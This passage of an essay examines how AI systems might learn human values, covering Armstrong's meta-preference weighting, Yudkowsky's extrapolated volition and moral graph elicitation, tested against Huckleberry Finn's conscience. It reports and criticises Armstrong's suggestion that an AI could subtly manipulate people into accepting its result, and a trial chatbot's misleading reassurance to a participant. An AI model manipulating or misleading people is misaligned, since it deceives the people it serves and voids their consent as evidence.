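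Unlike Fred's hatred, which counted for nothing once he disowned it, Marta's wish for revenge still counts for something. Her disapproval of that wish changes the result only if the disapproval is strong enough. Armstrong intends this, so that a vague desire to live up to some formal standard needn't overrule a strong love for a particular person. But a designer who turns to endorsement because intensity is hard to measure will still have to measure the intensity of the endorsement.

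If Marta were proud of being vengeful, her meta-preferences would make matters worse. Armstrong accepts that a method like this removes wishes based on false beliefs but doesn't remove wicked wishes, so a cruel person's utility function will be cruel.

Armstrong would also discount preferences about extreme situations. People may answer questions about heaven and hell, or about what we should do if plants were conscious, with great certainty, even though their usual concepts may not apply and their predictions may be wrong. For example, people who imagine achieving a great goal expect lasting satisfaction that they wouldn't feel. If Marta said that seeing her partner suffer for eternity would be worth 1,000 to her, that one answer would outweigh everything else she cares about unless the system discounted it.

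The discount would give less weight to the fanatic's belief that cars are sacred, but also to Marta's horror at an unfamiliar catastrophe, even though her horror might be justified. Armstrong suggests treating ambiguous extreme situations as slightly bad in themselves, so that the system avoids them unless it has a good reason not to.

The agenda leaves open how to combine different people's utility functions. In a separate post, Armstrong wrote that an obvious approach is to weight each person's utilities by intensity and add them up, but he doubted that this would be fair, because many people have preferences about how others live and a majority could impose theirs. Leaving out all preferences about other people would remove most people's support for human rights. Armstrong was more sympathetic to leaving out only the wish for others to suffer, much as Harsanyi proposed leaving out sadism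 and envy.

Armstrong admits that line is hard to draw, since wanting high status may be the same as wanting other people to have lower status. Armstrong would still allow punishment that deters others or gives a victim retribution. Marta is a victim, so her wish for revenge might be allowed.

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a method on real people. They define a value as something we look for when choosing that matters to us beyond its usefulness for the choice. For example, when you pick a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you look for one that is open and where you can talk intimately, but only being able to talk intimately counts as a value.

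Moral graph elicitation begins with a question that someone might ask ChatGPT. Participants chose one of three questions, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do homework, or someone who wants to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed them about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. When people replied with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made and what they had attended to when making them. The chatbot used the interview to write a "values card", which the participant could correct. The system then merged cards that meant the same thing.

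GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value clarified what had mattered about the old one or balanced it against other concerns. If most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context. For example, participants thought a parent trying to motivate a child became wiser by moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity. They did not rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment.

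To find the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. Each value starts with a small score and passes most of its score on to the values people consider wiser. Suppose that three values each have an arrow to A, and A has the only arrow to D. If every value starts with 0.15 and passes on 85% of its total, then

$$A = 0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.45 \approx 0.53 \qquad D = 0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.53 \approx 0.60$$

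D wins with one arrow, although A has three. The idea is that people who can recognise someone wiser than themselves will lead us, step by step, to values few people would have named. But a single mistaken arrow can also change the winner.

The votes don't record how strongly anyone feels, but the cards can mention feelings. One card, "Religious Adherence", lists feelings of loyalty and blessing among the things ChatGPT should attend to.

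The trial involved 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, who took a median of 15 minutes. They produced a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89.1% felt the process had represented them well. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report by the researchers' organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking and 75% said they had gained substantial respect for people across the political divide.

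These are good results for such a short exercise on abortion and the Capitol riot, but they mostly show that participants liked it. Klingefjord and colleagues also report that 89% of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair place on the graph. In an appendix, they describe what seems to be the same figure as the share of people with a less wise value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That would be far more impressive, because people can think the result was fair and still prefer their own value.

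The arrows may also be based on few votes. If all 500 people judged three stories each, they made 1,500 judgements, an average of at most 15 per arrow. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to make each move sound like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story may have swayed people.

Klingefjord and colleagues hope the method will find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. Their evidence is a value called "Informed Autonomy", which rose in the PageRank order, but not in a simple vote count, as more people took part. It was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion, appearing in 22% of their 60 conversations, or about 13. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

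They also found that participants were as likely to pick values that people had proposed for a different question (38.3%) as values for their own (38.2%). The researchers take this as a sign that values carry over to new situations. The result could equally mean that many of the cards were too general to distinguish one situation from another.

The 2024 paper left open whether users would prefer a model trained on a moral graph. *Wise AI*, a grant proposal by Klingefjord, described a plan to train an open model on synthetic data of this type and have crowd workers evaluate it, but the grant's final report gives no results. The Meaning Alignment Institute did release a small model, described in *WiseLLama-8B*, trained on invented conversations about value-laden subjects.

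The Meaning Alignment Institute's later work is broader. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences mix values with addictions, fads and social pressure, so AI systems and institutions need models that can distinguish values from the rest. They give moral graphs as an example, but describe the general approach as "still mostly theoretical". In February 2026, the institute's *Model Integrity and Character* praised Anthropic for giving Claude a constitution that describes its character, and preferred this to OpenAI's long list of rules.

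### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

All these proposals assume that people's considered views are usually better than their immediate feelings. Jonathan Bennett's "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974) describes a case where they are worse. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck's conscience torments him for helping Jim escape from slavery. He believes he is helping to rob Miss Watson, who owns Jim and has never harmed Huck. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. When two armed men ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, Huck can't bring himself to tell the truth.

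Huck thinks he was too weak to do the right thing, not that his principles are wrong. Bennett points out that Huck has plenty of arguments for turning Jim in, and only his feelings against it.

Suppose Huck has the same numbers as Marta. His sympathy for Jim has a weight of 8, and his duty to Miss Watson has a weight of 5. He disapproves of his sympathy by 6 points, which cuts its weight to 3.2, so the system helps him turn Jim in, and Jim is sent back to slavery. The system can't distinguish this case from Marta's, where the same calculation stopped her from ruining her partner, because the numbers are identical.

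Yudkowsky's proposal might do better, because it would correct Huck's false beliefs about Jim before determining what he wants. But Huck also wishes he were the sort of person who could do his duty, so the clause about the people we wish we were could remove his sympathy, as it removed Fred's hatred. The proposal would work here only if learning the facts convinced Huck that Jim's freedom matters more than Miss Watson's legal claim.

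The moral graph's interviewer would ask Huck about a real choice and what he noticed while making it, which makes his sympathy more likely to come up. His neighbours would then judge which value was wiser. If they were a representative sample of white Missourians in the 1840s, most might say that Huck would become wiser by learning to respect other people's property.

Bennett advises using our sympathies to check our principles, but he doesn't think we should always follow them. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor may feel like holding the child close and keeping the doctor away, and she would be wrong to do so. Bennett contrasts Huck, who let his sympathy override a bad morality, with Heinrich Himmler, who took pride in overcoming sympathy and in 1943 praised SS generals for becoming hard enough to carry out mass murder.

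### Feelings as evidence

Some philosophers would say that Huck learned something true from his feelings. According to Christine Tappolet, emotions are a type of perception, so to fear something is to perceive it as dangerous, much as we see something as red. Like optical illusions, emotions can be wrong and can persist after we know they are wrong. A nervous passenger may still be afraid after learning that flying is safe. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, though he cannot put this into words, and that he acts for a good moral reason.

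Critics reply that emotions need reasons in a way that perceptions don't. We can ask someone to justify being afraid of a dog, but it would be strange to ask them to justify seeing that the dog is brown. People's emotions also absorb the prejudices of their time. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. Their considered view of slavery was right and their disgust was wrong, which is the reverse of Huck's case.

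A designer would do better to treat the feeling as evidence during reflection and ask what it is responding to. Ranking feeling above judgement, or judgement above feeling, doesn't solve the problem. Huck might answer that Jim trusts him and misses his children, which are reasons not to turn Jim in that Huck left out when he consulted his conscience. Marta might answer that her partner lied and took her savings. That is a reason to make him pay her back, and perhaps to punish him, but not to ruin him.

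This distinguishes Huck from Marta, which the weights could not do. However, it requires someone to judge which reasons for a feeling are good, and designers who set out to learn people's values hoped to avoid making that judgement themselves.

A feeling can count as evidence without being weighted by its intensity. The mock jurors' outrage was a reasonable sign that a company had behaved badly, but a poor measure of how much the customer had lost.

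### Who runs the reflection?

Yudkowsky doesn't trust people to extrapolate each other's wishes very far. He thinks a helpful friend should accept it when someone has heard an argument and still disagrees. Nor should anyone believe a politician who claims to be carrying out a person's real wishes while that person protests. In his view, humans are bad at such predictions and too willing to interfere for other people's good. An AI might have neither fault, but the person whose wishes it extrapolated would have no easy way to check.

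Yudkowsky considers a safeguard called a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and says only yes or no. The danger is that a judge from 1800 might have said no to the America of 2000. The programmers could also shut the AI down themselves before they set it irrevocably in motion, but they might not know that they should if nobody had looked at the predicted outcome.

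Armstrong predicts that when an AI tells people what they really prefer, they will almost inevitably say it is wrong. People might accept the result more readily if they helped construct it. Armstrong also suggests that, if we were confident the result was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. This would be a serious mistake, because their agreement would then be no evidence that the AI had got their preferences right.

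The moral graph trial shows that an interviewer can lead people unintentionally. One participant first said that abortion was murder, and eventually got a card called "Religious Adherence", which asked ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant approved it only for Christians, because they thought encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist would promote a false religion. The chatbot conducting the interview replied that the card was about ChatGPT's interactions with this participant and wouldn't guide its conversations with all users. The participant objected again, was reassured again, and then accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians".

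That reassurance was misleading. The trial aimed to build one graph for one model that would serve everybody, and the card as written applied to users of any faith. Many people would prefer the card to the participant's own view, but the participant had not endorsed it. A survey that counted the participant as agreeing would overstate how well the process represented people.

### Does the result depend on the procedure?

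Yudkowsky concedes that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each of which would look best by its own standards. The order in which people's wishes are extrapolated and combined may also matter. In a forum discussion titled *CEV*, one contributor argues that wishes become harder to reconcile the further we extrapolate them, so we should combine them first.

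Suppose a couple both want a week at the lakes, but after a year of reflection one would want to go to a monastery and the other to a jungle. If we combine their current wishes, they go to the lakes and can spend the year considering which lake. They would no longer agree on a destination if we extrapolated each person's wishes before combining them.

Under the proposal on Arbital, the AI should leave alone any matter on which people's extrapolated wishes disagree, such as pizza toppings. If those wishes disagreed about everything, even whether to survive, that would suggest the designers had chosen a silly way of extrapolating and should reconsider it. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. But a designer who keeps trying until the answer looks sensible is partly testing it against her own values, and with enough attempts she could get any answer she wanted.

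Letting people reflect together doesn't remove the problem, since discussion made the mock juries' punishment ratings more extreme. For moral graphs, researchers could measure how much the procedure matters by having GPT-4 write equally persuasive stories in both directions. Some participants would read about a parent who moves from discipline to curiosity, and others would read the reverse. If most people in both groups said that the parent had become wiser, the arrows would be measuring the quality of the stories.

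### Do articulate people gain?

Counting what people would want if they were better informed helps some who would otherwise lose out. Ana, the resident with asthma, stayed quiet at the public meeting because she didn't know where the lorries would go. An AI that worked out what she would want if she knew could give full weight to how much she had at stake.

Some people are muddled because the choice is hard. A daughter deciding whether to move her father into a care home would feel guilty if he went and resent him if he stayed, and more information might not help. Her brother, who lives abroad, has a simple rule that families look after their own. Her wish is muddled by Yudkowsky's standard and his isn't, so his may get more weight even though she has far more at stake.

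People who have thought a lot about their own preferences may also gain. Armstrong expects philosophers to end up with more idealised utility functions because they have strong meta-preferences. If two people have the same wish for revenge, the one who has never considered whether they approve of it will keep it at full strength.

Moral graphs should be easier for people who find it hard to explain themselves, since a chatbot asks them questions and writes a card describing what they value. The sliders for value-weighted social media feeds offer less help, because people must already know how much they care about each value. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants ended up with a card, but confident speakers may still be better at noticing that a card is wrong and insisting on a correction.

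Huck Finn could explain his duty to Miss Watson much better than his loyalty to Jim, so even a patient interviewer who wanted a tidy card might record only the duty. It would be better to record that he couldn't turn Jim in and didn't know why, and to show that to other participants, one of whom might be able to explain it.
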